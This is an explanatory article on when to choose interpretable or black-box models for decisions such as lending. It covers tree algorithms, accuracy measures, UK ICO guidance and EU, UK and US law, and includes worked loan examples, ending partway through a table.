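# Choosing between interpretable and black-box models in decision support: when and how to add complexity

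## Simple and opaque models, and the question of which to use

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or which patient to treat first. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on an index card. Others are opaque, combining so many calculations that even the analyst who trained them cannot follow how an input leads to an output. The people who build or commission a model have to choose between the two kinds, and the opaque kind sometimes predicts better. Most of the evidence on this choice concerns tables of data, with one row per person and one column per fact.

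Take a loan. An applicant has held her present job for three years, has never defaulted, has a permanent contract and has almost no savings. The lender's model is a tree of four questions:

1. Has she held her job for more than five years? If yes, grant the loan. If no, go on.
2. Has she ever defaulted? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
3. Is her job permanent? If no, refuse. If yes, go on.
4. Does she have more than £2,000 in savings? If yes, grant. If no, refuse.

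The loan officer answers the tree's four questions no, no, yes, no, and refuses the loan. The officer can see the whole reason for the refusal: the applicant's savings are too low, and £2,000 would have changed the decision. The officer can also see what the tree leaves out, such as her income, and judge whether anything it omits should count in her favour.

A tree like this, which can reach a decision at every question, is called a *fast-and-frugal tree*. The example is invented but resembles a real one. In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) fitted a five-question tree to data on 4,445 short-term loans in the UK. The questions cover years in the job, past defaults, a fixed job, home ownership and savings. In the test data, 404 applicants had more than five years in their job, so the tree would approve their loans after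 the first question. Of these applicants, 354 repaid and 50 defaulted.

Now suppose the lender instead uses a random forest of 500 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past loans. An application passes through perhaps ten questions in each tree, and the forest's output is the average of the 500 results. For this applicant the output is 0.31, an estimated 31% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.25. The officer sees only the 0.31. Someone could print the trees and trace her application through some 5,000 questions, but they would end up with 500 partial answers and no explanation to give her. If a clerk had mistyped her income, the officer could not tell from the output.

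### What the terms mean

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, defines a *decision support tool* as any system that supports the process of deciding. Such a tool does not have to give an answer, though most research is on tools that give one, as both loan models do.

An *interpretable model* is one that a person can read and follow all the way from inputs to output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines a strict version of this, called simulatability, in which a person can use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. He also describes a weaker property, decomposability, in which each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind.

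A *black-box* or opaque model is one that a person cannot follow. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives two possible causes: the model is too complicated, or its owner keeps it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. Rudin judges from its documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. She compares it with a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models have similar error rates on the Broward County data. The remedy for opacity depends on its cause, because a buyer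 can sometimes remove secrecy by contract, without any new modelling.

A *post hoc explanation* is an approximate account of a black-box model's behaviour, which someone produces after training it. SHAP, a widely used method, splits a single prediction into a contribution from each input, so that an officer might read that short tenure added six points to the applicant's risk and low savings four. Another method, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction moves as one input changes. These accounts are approximations, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, warn that they may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision. With an interpretable model the explanation and the model are the same thing. (Rudin goes further and argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining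 black boxes.)

### The range of model types

The usual models for tables run roughly from the most readable to the least.

| Model type | How it turns inputs into a prediction | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list, fast-and-frugal tree | A few if–then questions in a fixed order | The whole model |
| Decision tree | Branching questions that end in a verdict | The whole model if small, one route if large |
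| Linear or logistic regression | A weighted sum of the inputs | One weight per input |
| Generalized additive model (GAM) | A sum of one curve per input | One plot per input |
| Ensemble of trees | An average or sum over hundreds of trees | The output, plus post hoc explanations |
| Neural network | Many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them | The output, plus post hoc explanations |
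| Pretrained model for tables | A neural network, already trained on other tables, that takes past cases and the new case together | The output, plus post hoc explanations |

The step from regression to GAM is easiest to see in symbols. If $p$ is the probability of default and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the inputs, logistic regression fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k,$$

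and a GAM replaces each straight-line term $\beta_j x_j$ with a curve $f_j(x_j)$. Under the regression, every extra year in a job changes the log-odds of default by the same amount. Under the GAM, the risk can fall steeply for ten years and then level off, and the analyst can look at the plot and ask whether that is plausible. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) places GAMs between linear models and black boxes for this reason: the curves can take any shape, but since no input's effect depends on another's, much of the readability of a linear model survives.

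In credit scoring, logistic regression is the traditional readable choice, and *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) attributes the later popularity of tree ensembles to their higher predictive performance. But *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that on data from Lending Club, a US lending platform, readable models with only 10 inputs performed comparably to XGBoost, a standard program for building ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Among the readable types, a model's place in the table does not predict its accuracy. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They found a fairly stable ranking for predicting quantities, with one kind of GAM and a method that searches for short formulas at the top, but no stable ranking for predicting yes-or-no outcomes,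 which is what a loan decision needs.

Pretrained models for tables are the newest kind of opaque model. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network that the company trained entirely on synthetic tables. The version that predicts categories, such as yes or no, has 53 million parameters. A user supplies past cases along with new ones and gets predictions in a single pass, with no separate training. On TabArena, a standard benchmark, TabPFN-3 outperforms ensembles of trees, even those tuned for hours. But a benchmark average doesn't reliably predict which model will do better on a given dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data. On a small diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. On two large collections of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored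 lower, with 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU, and these differences exceed the uncertainty. So a team that wants to know what an opaque model could add should try more than one kind.

The order in the table is rough because size matters as much as type. A balanced tree with 500 leaves has about nine questions on each route, so an officer could still trace a single refusal. But nobody could read all 500 routes together and describe how the lender treats people with low savings, and in that respect the tree is no easier to read than an ensemble. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable by nature, and thinks a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about linear models with hundreds of inputs.

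Proposals differ on how small a model must be for people to understand it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* suggests that an ordinary person can grasp a regression on two variables, or a tree two questions deep with four leaves. That standard seems too strict, because it would rule out the four-question loan tree, which an officer could memorize in a minute. Rudin cites the psychologists' figure of seven items, give or take two, and Gadzinski and Castello put the limit at three to seven.

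A model with a readable structure also needs inputs that people can understand. An officer learns nothing from a weight on "factor 17". Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead, because it depends on which other inputs are in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

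### Measuring performance

Comparing a readable model with an opaque one requires a measure of how well each predicts. Suppose a lender tests the four-question tree on 1,000 past loans not used to fit it, and counts default as the positive outcome.

| | Tree predicts default | Tree predicts repayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaulted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Borrower repaid | 180 | 720 | 900 |

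*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, here (60 + 720) / 1,000, or 78%. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases it classifies correctly, here 60 of 100 defaulters, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases it classifies correctly, here 720 of 900 repayers, or 80%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 70%.

Accuracy alone can badly mislead when one outcome is rare. A lender who grants every loan is right 900 times in 1,000, for an accuracy of 90%, and catches no defaulter. The balanced accuracy of that policy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy has an assumption of its own, namely that the two rates matter equally. Gadzinski and Castello give the general form,

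$$\text{weighted accuracy} = w \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-w) \cdot \text{specificity},$$

where a lender who fears defaults more than lost customers sets $w$ above 0.5.

These measures are all calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, but a forest gives a score. A cut-off turns the score into a verdict, and each cut-off produces its own table of counts, and so its own sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) for every cut-off, and the *AUC* is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

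Comparing the AUCs of simple and complex models can mislead when one model gives only yes-or-no outputs. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, part of the manual for a popular programming library, notes that such a model's AUC equals its balanced accuracy, so the tree's AUC is 0.70. If the forest's is 0.76, some of the difference may come from comparing one cut-off with a whole range of them. The analyst can avoid this by scoring each applicant with the default rate among past applicants who reached the same endpoint in the tree.

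AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. If they are, halving them all makes them wrong but leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. For medical models, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, and a measure of clinical benefit. It warns against using accuracy at most of the cut-offs that clinicians use, because a model with the wrong probabilities can score higher there than one with the right ones.

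### Who needs to understand what

None of these measures shows whether the people involved with a model understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system, including the regulators who audit it and the people whose records were used to train it. Three kinds of people matter most for the choice of model.

The *analyst* builds the model and needs to see how it works to find errors and improve it. The *decision-maker* uses the model's advice and needs to know when to overrule it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that a doctor who does not know which predictors a model relies on cannot check them against medical knowledge, and so has little basis for overruling a diagnosis. The *person the decision is about* wants to know why it was made and whether there is anything to contest or change,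 but does not necessarily need to inspect the model to find out. Grote thinks individual explanations burden patients, who do better with general information about the model from their doctor.

The decision-maker is not always obvious. In the loan case, Tomsett and colleagues treat the senior staff who set the lending rule as the decision-makers, since the employee at the counter only passes on the result. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes a lending process in which clear cases are approved or rejected immediately and risk analysts review only the unclear ones. A model that the analysts can read does little to help applicants whose cases they never review.

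The interests of these people can also conflict. An applicant who knows the lender's rule can work towards meeting it, but the lender may fear that she will game it. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. Rudin answers that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that improving one's score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, who said that the people who build, check and use a model also negotiate what counts as interpretable.

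### The disagreement, and an order for the choice

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability should matter. Rudin treats black-box models as a last resort in high-stakes decisions. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well, and says she has not yet found a case that required one in her own work in medicine, criminal justice and finance. The opposing view, which Grote calls reliabilism, puts accuracy first. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials have shown a benefit, and reliabilists would hold models to that standard alone. Grote himself favours interpretable designs, partly because a model's performance carries over from one hospital to another less dependably than a drug's effect does. The two views conflict mainly when the simple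 model is less accurate, which is a good reason to measure the difference in accuracy first.

Gadzinski and Castello recommend starting with a simple model and adding complexity only if needed. Moving to a more complex model after trying and measuring a simpler one is *escalation*. For a lender, it would go like this:

1. Set the requirements before fitting anything: who must understand the model, and how much accuracy the lender would give up to keep it simple. That amount is the *margin*.
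2. Build the best simple model the data allow.
3. Train a complex *challenger model* beside it, purely for comparison, and measure the *accuracy gap* between the two on unseen cases.
4. Try to close the gap. The challenger may reveal a pattern that the simple model can absorb, and where several models are about equally accurate, the people who will use them can choose.
5. If the gap still exceeds the margin, decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability, given what each kind of error costs and how people act on advice they can or cannot follow.
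6. Before handing every case to the black box, check whether a *hybrid model* would do, in which the simple model keeps the cases it handles well and the black box gets the rest.

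## Setting requirements before fitting a model

Before anyone fits a model, the team should write down what the model is for and what would count as good enough. For the lender, the record needs six entries:

1. **The decision.** Granting or refusing a loan is a different task from picking out applications for an officer to review, and a model that does one well may do the other badly.
2. **Who must understand what.** The loan officer may need to follow every refusal from start to finish, while the applicant needs the reason for hers and an idea of what would have changed it.
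3. **The cost of each error.** Lending to someone who defaults costs the lender money. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs it a customer, and costs the applicant a loan.
4. **The performance measure**, along with the data on which the analyst will calculate it.
5. **The margin**, in units of that measure.
6. **Who may approve escalation.** Analysts who have spent a month on a random forest will probably want to see it used, so the approval should rest with someone else, preferably someone who would have to defend a refusal to an applicant.

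### Why the margin has to come first

Suppose the lender tests the models without setting requirements first. On the 1,000 past loans from the earlier example, the four-question tree had a balanced accuracy of 70%. The forest correctly classifies 70 of the 100 defaulters and 702 of the 900 repayers, for a balanced accuracy of 74%, four points higher than the tree's.

A manager who likes the tree can now say that five points is an acceptable loss for a model the officers can read. A colleague who likes the forest can say that the lender should never give up more than three. Both figures sound reasonable, but both managers chose theirs after seeing the four-point gap. Because the lender hadn't already set a margin, the same result can justify either model.

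A team that has not chosen its measure in advance can just as easily pick one that favors the model it prefers. The tree is more accurate than the forest, at 78% against 77.2%, so its supporter could cite accuracy and avoid the argument about margins. The forest catches ten more defaulters than the tree but turns away 18 more people who would have repaid, so it saves the lender money only if a missed default costs more than 1.8 times as much as a lost customer. A team that has not estimated this cost ratio in advance can also pick one that suits its preference.

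Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a cheaper or milder treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one, and they are expected to set the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before the trial starts. A modelling team can do the same by recording its margin in a dated document. It may revise the margin later, for example because the cost of defaults has doubled, as long as it records the change and the reason and keeps the old version. Because any measured difference in performance between the models is uncertain, the document should also state how the analyst will test that difference against the margin.

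A strict reliabilist would naturally set the margin at zero and take the more accurate model, however small its lead. A lender that sets a positive margin is placing a value on readability, and must state how much accuracy it would give up for a readable model.

### The ICO and Turing procedure

The best-known official procedure for choosing between the two kinds of model is British. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It forms part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that they published in May 2020. The relevant chapter, the ICO's *Task 3*, covers models that an organisation buys as well as those it builds, and takes the choice in roughly this order:

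1. **Domain.** Find out what standards of justification the field already has. In credit, the ICO thinks, these largely dictate fully transparent systems. In medicine they largely dictate extensive testing and validation.
2. **Impact.** Consider what the model could do to people. A random forest that sorts applicants at a licensing agency is a different matter from one that sorts patients in an emergency department. Where little is at stake and the data are not sensitive, there is less need to spend heavily on a model that is both accurate and highly interpretable.
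3. **Existing system.** Measure the performance and the interpretability of whatever the organisation uses now, as a baseline for judging a more complex replacement.
4. **Kind of data.** For data about people's demographic characteristics, behaviour or social circumstances, give priority to an interpretable model and avoid black boxes. For biological or physical data, more complex systems may be appropriate if the purpose is scientific insight, such as predicting protein structures, or operational, such as steering a vehicle.
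5. **Interpretable techniques where possible.** Try rule lists, trees, regressions and GAMs before anything opaque. Careful preparation of the data and repeated refinement can make them more accurate, and starting with a black box may waste effort.
6. **Conditions for a black box.** Use one only after considering its impacts and risks, and only if the use case and the organisation's own capacity support it. Post hoc explanation tools must also be able to give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a result.

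The fourth step has a stricter rule for what the ICO calls unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensor or text from social media. An organisation that uses such data for decisions about individuals should choose a transparent model and record what each input is supposed to reveal about the person. A lender that feeds GPS locations into a credit model, for instance, has to state what a location is meant to show about creditworthiness.

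The ICO found that some banks and insurers train opaque challenger models but use interpretable ones for decisions about customers. It accepts using challengers for comparison, for insight, and for selecting or constructing inputs, provided the organisation documents them, even those used only as benchmarks. If insights from a challenger enter into actual decisions, the organisation must hold it to the same explainability standards as the model in use. The ICO's example is sharing benchmark results with the staff who make the decisions, so a lender that shows its officers the forest's results beside the tree's must hold the forest to those standards too.

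This rule is hard to apply to the fourth step of escalation, in which the team adds a pattern found by the challenger to the simple model. Read literally, the rule treats a cut-off borrowed from the forest as an insight that enters into decisions, so the forest would have to meet a standard of explainability it was not built to meet. But the ICO also expressly allows teams to use challengers to shape the inputs of an interpretable model, provided that they justify each constructed input and note what it represents. The rule should probably be read as requiring the borrowed cut-off to have its own justification, in terms that a credit officer would accept.

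The ICO also asks organisations to document how they chose the model, particularly if it is a black box. They should record which data they used for training, which for testing and which they held back. For each update, they should record what changed and how it affects the outputs. They should also name a person or team responsible for validating the explanations.

The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice and not a statutory code, so none of this is binding in itself. The guidance was also under review in December 2025, according to a notice on its front page, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had changed UK data protection law. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds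 the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A week later the regulator still listed the 2020 document among the guidance it was building on, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes a statutory code on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. An organisation can use the 2020 procedure now, and should expect to check its choice against the code later.

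### Leslie's earlier guidelines

Much of the procedure comes from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the public sector written at the Turing Institute a year earlier. It gives three guidelines on choosing a model: look first at context, impact and the needs of the field; use standard interpretable techniques when possible; and, if considering a black box, weigh the risks, examine the available explanation tools and draw up a plan. The ICO's version repeats whole passages, including the comparison between the licensing agency and the emergency department.

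Leslie wants a team using a black-box model to write an "interpretability action plan". The plan sets out how the team will explain the model, at which stages of the project it will build the explanations, how it will deliver them to people without technical training, who is responsible for each part, and when the team will review progress. The ICO's later procedure recommends many of the same activities, but the main thing missing from it is a single document with names and dates. Leslie also usefully suggests asking how any explanation tool's output might mislead or confuse.

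The ICO added the rules on challenger models and the distinction between social and physical data, neither of which is in Leslie's guidelines on model choice. Leslie looks instead at the structure of the data. He thinks interpretable techniques are often preferable where the data lend themselves to well-structured, meaningful inputs and experts can build their knowledge into the model, but that the most effective methods for images, speech and video are likely to be opaque.

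### Two weaknesses in the guidance

Neither document gives a figure for how much accuracy an organisation should be willing to lose, or tells the organisation to set one. The ICO wants interpretable techniques "when possible" and explanations that are "reasonably sufficient". With a four-point gap, the lender could write a respectable justification for either the tree or the forest and satisfy the procedure. Engineering advice has the same omission. The SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible*, part of a catalogue of good practice in machine learning, recommends interpretable models even if this means forgoing "small" performance benefits, but does not define "small".

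A regulator has good reason not to set a universal figure for acceptable accuracy loss, because losing two points of balanced accuracy might be trivial in a model that routes complaints and intolerable in one that detects sepsis. But the ICO could have required each organisation to set and date its own figure. The current procedure produces a record of deliberation but doesn't guarantee that the deliberation came before the results.

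The second weakness is the distinction between social and physical data, because a team can learn little from the subject of its data about whether it needs a complex model. Leslie's criterion, the structure of the data, is a better guide to where complexity is likely to help. A GAM may do perfectly well on a table of blood results, which is biological data but has only a few dozen meaningful columns. Social media posts are social data, yet a readable model may struggle with them because they are free text. The distinction still has some merit, since social data can contain traces of past discrimination, and an analyst is more likely to notice that postcode is standing in for ethnicity if she can see what the model does with postcode.

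Physical data can share the social problem, as the ICO notes that a biomedical dataset may represent some groups poorly. High physical risk does not clearly favour a black-box model. The ICO advises giving heavy weight to safety and performance in high-impact uses of physical data, which may favour the most accurate model, but Leslie argues that safety in medicine and transport requires people to verify that a system has learned its task properly, and that is easier with a model they can read. The ICO's permission for complexity covers scientific insight and operational functions, so a hospital that uses blood results to decide whom to treat cannot simply rely on it. A team would do better to use the kind of data to decide which harms to look for, and the measured gap to decide whether it needs a complex model.

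### What the law requires in late 2026

The main laws that apply to these decisions in the EU, the UK and the US require organisations to explain the decisions or supervise the systems behind them. None of these laws forbids black-box models as such, but using one can make both duties harder to meet.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard her case, however, the information she received pointed to very good credit standing.

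According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, such a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

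The ruling therefore places requirements on lenders using either kind of model. A lender with the four-question tree cannot just send the tree to a refused applicant. It should tell her that her savings were too low and that more than £2,000 would have changed the outcome. A lender with a forest can look for a similar statement by raising her savings in the data and running the forest again. It is less clear whether SHAP would satisfy the ruling, since it gives an approximate account and the Court requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

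These rights concern decisions based solely on automated processing, but they can still apply when a person is involved. In an earlier case, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

**UK data protection.** Since 5 February 2026, new rules have replaced the UK GDPR's previous restriction on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. *What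 are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator (the ICO), adds that an organisation must understand the rules behind its automated decisions, or the factors that influenced them, well enough to explain them. The option of explaining factors rather than rules could allow a black-box model. The draft also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. A single decision tree inherently provides a useful trail, unlike a forest of 500 trees.

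**The EU AI Act** classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and must design it so that people can oversee and override it. A black box with good documentation and explanations could meet these duties, which do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit, and to August 2028 for some other systems, but has not changed the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only gained time, since the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive. The duties matter to a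 team choosing a model now because a system built in 2026 will probably still be running when they begin.

**US credit law.** Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision, so a lender using a forest model needs a reliable way to identify them. The American rule requires less than the European ruling in one respect, because the lender may name "length of employment" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

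In credit, convention may be stricter than the law. The ICO thinks the sector's standards largely require transparent models, but a lender can lawfully use a black box if it can give accurate reasons for its decisions.

### A completed requirements record

The record below belongs to an invented UK lender. About one in ten of its applicants would default. Missing a default costs the lender £1,800, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it £200. Among 1,000 applicants, raising sensitivity by one percentage point catches one more defaulter, and raising specificity by one point accepts nine more people who would repay. Either improvement saves £1,800, so the lender chose balanced accuracy, which weights the two rates equally.

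| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 December 2026, before any model fitting |
| Decision | Grant or refuse a personal loan of up to £5,000. About 20,000 applications a year. A loan officer decides and may overrule the model. |
| Existing system | A ten-item scorecard from 2019, with a balanced accuracy of 66% on last year's loans. Any replacement must beat it. |
| Who must understand what | Officer: the full route to each verdict, within two minutes. Applicant: the main reasons for a refusal, and a change that would have reversed it. Analyst and auditor: the whole model. |
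| Data | Employment, income, savings and repayment history. No phone or social media data. Outcomes are known only for loans that the lender granted. |
| Cost of errors | Missed default: £1,800. Refused repayer: £200, plus a cost to the applicant that the lender has not priced. |
| Performance measure | Balanced accuracy on the latest six months of loans, which the analyst holds back until the final test. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration reported beside it. |
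| Margin | Two points of balanced accuracy, worth about £144,000 a year. The lender will pay up to that for a model its officers can read. |
| Challengers | One ensemble of trees and one pretrained model for tables, for comparison and ideas only. Officers do not see their outputs. |
| Approval of escalation | Head of lending and data protection officer, jointly. The modelling team may recommend but not approve. |
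| Conditions for a black box | Gap above the margin after an attempt to close it; tested explanations; a plan with names and dates for delivering them; a check that refusal reasons are accurate. |
| Legal check | UK safeguards for automated decisions apply if officers rarely depart from the model. Review again when the statutory code appears. |
| Changes | Dated, with reasons, and signed by both approvers. Earlier versions stay on file. |

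## Building the best simple model

The hypothetical lender will give up two points of balanced accuracy for a model its officers can read. In the earlier example, the forest led the tree by four points, which would justify escalating to the forest. But a carelessly built tree can widen that gap. If the lender could raise its simple model from 70% to 72%, the gap would shrink to two points, which is within the margin, and the forest would no longer be justified.

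In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared the typical errors of several models that predicted bicycle hires from 13 inputs. Linear regression had an error of 142, and a GAM had an error of 100. The error fell to 49 when the same program could also use pairs of inputs, so that the effect of one could depend on the other. The better of the two black boxes had an error of 41, so its advantage depends heavily on which simple model it is compared with. On Koike's three yes-or-no tasks, however, adding pairs raised the AUC by at most 0.008, so a team can't tell in advance whether a richer simple model will help.

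Researchers make this mistake too. One paper reported that IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks, could outperform the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of GAM that Koike used. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often better. They attribute the earlier result to the paper's use of an EBM with no feature pairs.

### Fitting a fast-and-frugal tree

*FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) describes a free program that builds fast-and-frugal trees from data. Its main algorithm, ifan, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the lender has 100 past loans, 20 of which defaulted, and four inputs: past defaults, savings, years in the job and age. The lender limits the tree to three questions (the program's usual limit is four).

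**Choose a cut-off for each input.** The algorithm tries a range of cut-offs for each numerical input, treats each one as if it were the whole model, and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy. For savings, three of the candidates are:

| Predict default if savings are below | Defaulters caught | Repayers refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 66% |
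| £2,000 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 70% |
| £4,000 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 65% |

The cut-off for savings is therefore £2,000. The same search gives a cut-off of five years for time in the job.

**Rank the inputs.** Past default has a balanced accuracy of 72.5% on its own, low savings 70%, short tenure 67.5% and age 54%. The algorithm keeps the top three in that order and drops age. The 100 loans now fall into eight groups:

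| Past default | Low savings | Short tenure | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | 12 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | 16 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 36 |

**The model builder makes one tree for each possible pattern of exits.** Each question before the last has one exit, so either a "yes" leads straight to refusal or a "no" leads straight to a loan. The last question leads to refusal or a loan, depending on the answer. With three questions there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible trees, and with four there are eight.

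| First question: past default? | Second question: low savings? | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: refuse | Yes: refuse | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Yes: refuse | No: grant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No: grant | Yes: refuse | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| No: grant | No: grant | 25% | 99% | 62% |

All four trees use the same questions in the same order. Only the exits differ, and they move sensitivity from 25% to 95%.

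The algorithm prunes the tree by removing lower questions that decide fewer than 10% of the cases. In the second tree, the three questions decide 24, 55 and 21 loans, so all of them stay. If the last had decided only six, the algorithm would have dropped it, and either answer to the savings question would have led to a verdict.

With sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, the second tree scores highest and is selected. Using this tree, the lender refuses anyone with a past default, grants a loan to anyone else with at least £2,000 in savings, and decides the rest by time in the job. The lender asks about two questions per applicant on average. If the lender put more than 70% of the weight on sensitivity, the first tree would score highest instead. By default, the weight affects only this final selection, not how the trees are built.

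*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) explores the exits in another way. To build rules for allocating medical treatment, it grows two candidate trees at each step, one for each direction of exit, and chooses among the finished trees at the end.

The choice of algorithm greatly affects a tree's accuracy. Phillips and colleagues compared ifan with two older methods, max and zig-zag, which use the median of each input as its cut-off. Over ten public datasets, the mean balanced accuracy on unseen cases was 0.81 for ifan, 0.75 for zig-zag and 0.64 for max. A team using max would have lost an average of 17 percentage points compared with ifan, and might well have blamed the loss on the simplicity of the trees.

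Ifan's main shortcut is to set each cut-off and rank using all the cases, ignoring the other inputs. The best savings cut-off for people who have never defaulted, for example, may not be £2,000. A variant called dfan recalculates the cut-offs and ranks at each question, using only the cases still undecided. It did no better than ifan on the ten datasets, perhaps because it fitted more noise in the smaller groups.

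Fast-and-frugal trees do badly when many inputs each carry a little information. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten inputs with equal weights. The sum of the inputs predicts well, so a regression will beat any tree of three or four questions. An analyst can suspect this pattern when every input scores barely above 50% in the ranking and logistic regression still performs well. If the weights are very unequal, a short tree can do well by using only the inputs with the largest weights.

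### Fitting a sparse tree

In an ordinary decision tree, either answer to a question can lead to another question. The standard algorithms grow the tree greedily. They choose the question that best separates the cases, then the best next question within each branch, and prune the tree at the end.

A greedy algorithm can miss good trees. Suppose that seaside hotel staff default on loans due in winter, and heating engineers on loans due in summer. Neither occupation nor season predicts default on its own. Splitting on either one first therefore brings no gain, so the algorithm may start with a weaker input and never find the pair. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that the analyst also cannot tell how far a greedy tree falls short of the best one.

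Their program, GOSDT, searches for the best tree directly. It minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda H_d,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the error of tree $d$ on the training data, $H_d$ is its number of leaves (endpoints), and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to earn its place.

The lender's data show how the price works. Take the error to be one minus balanced accuracy:

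| Tree | Leaves | Error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.04 |
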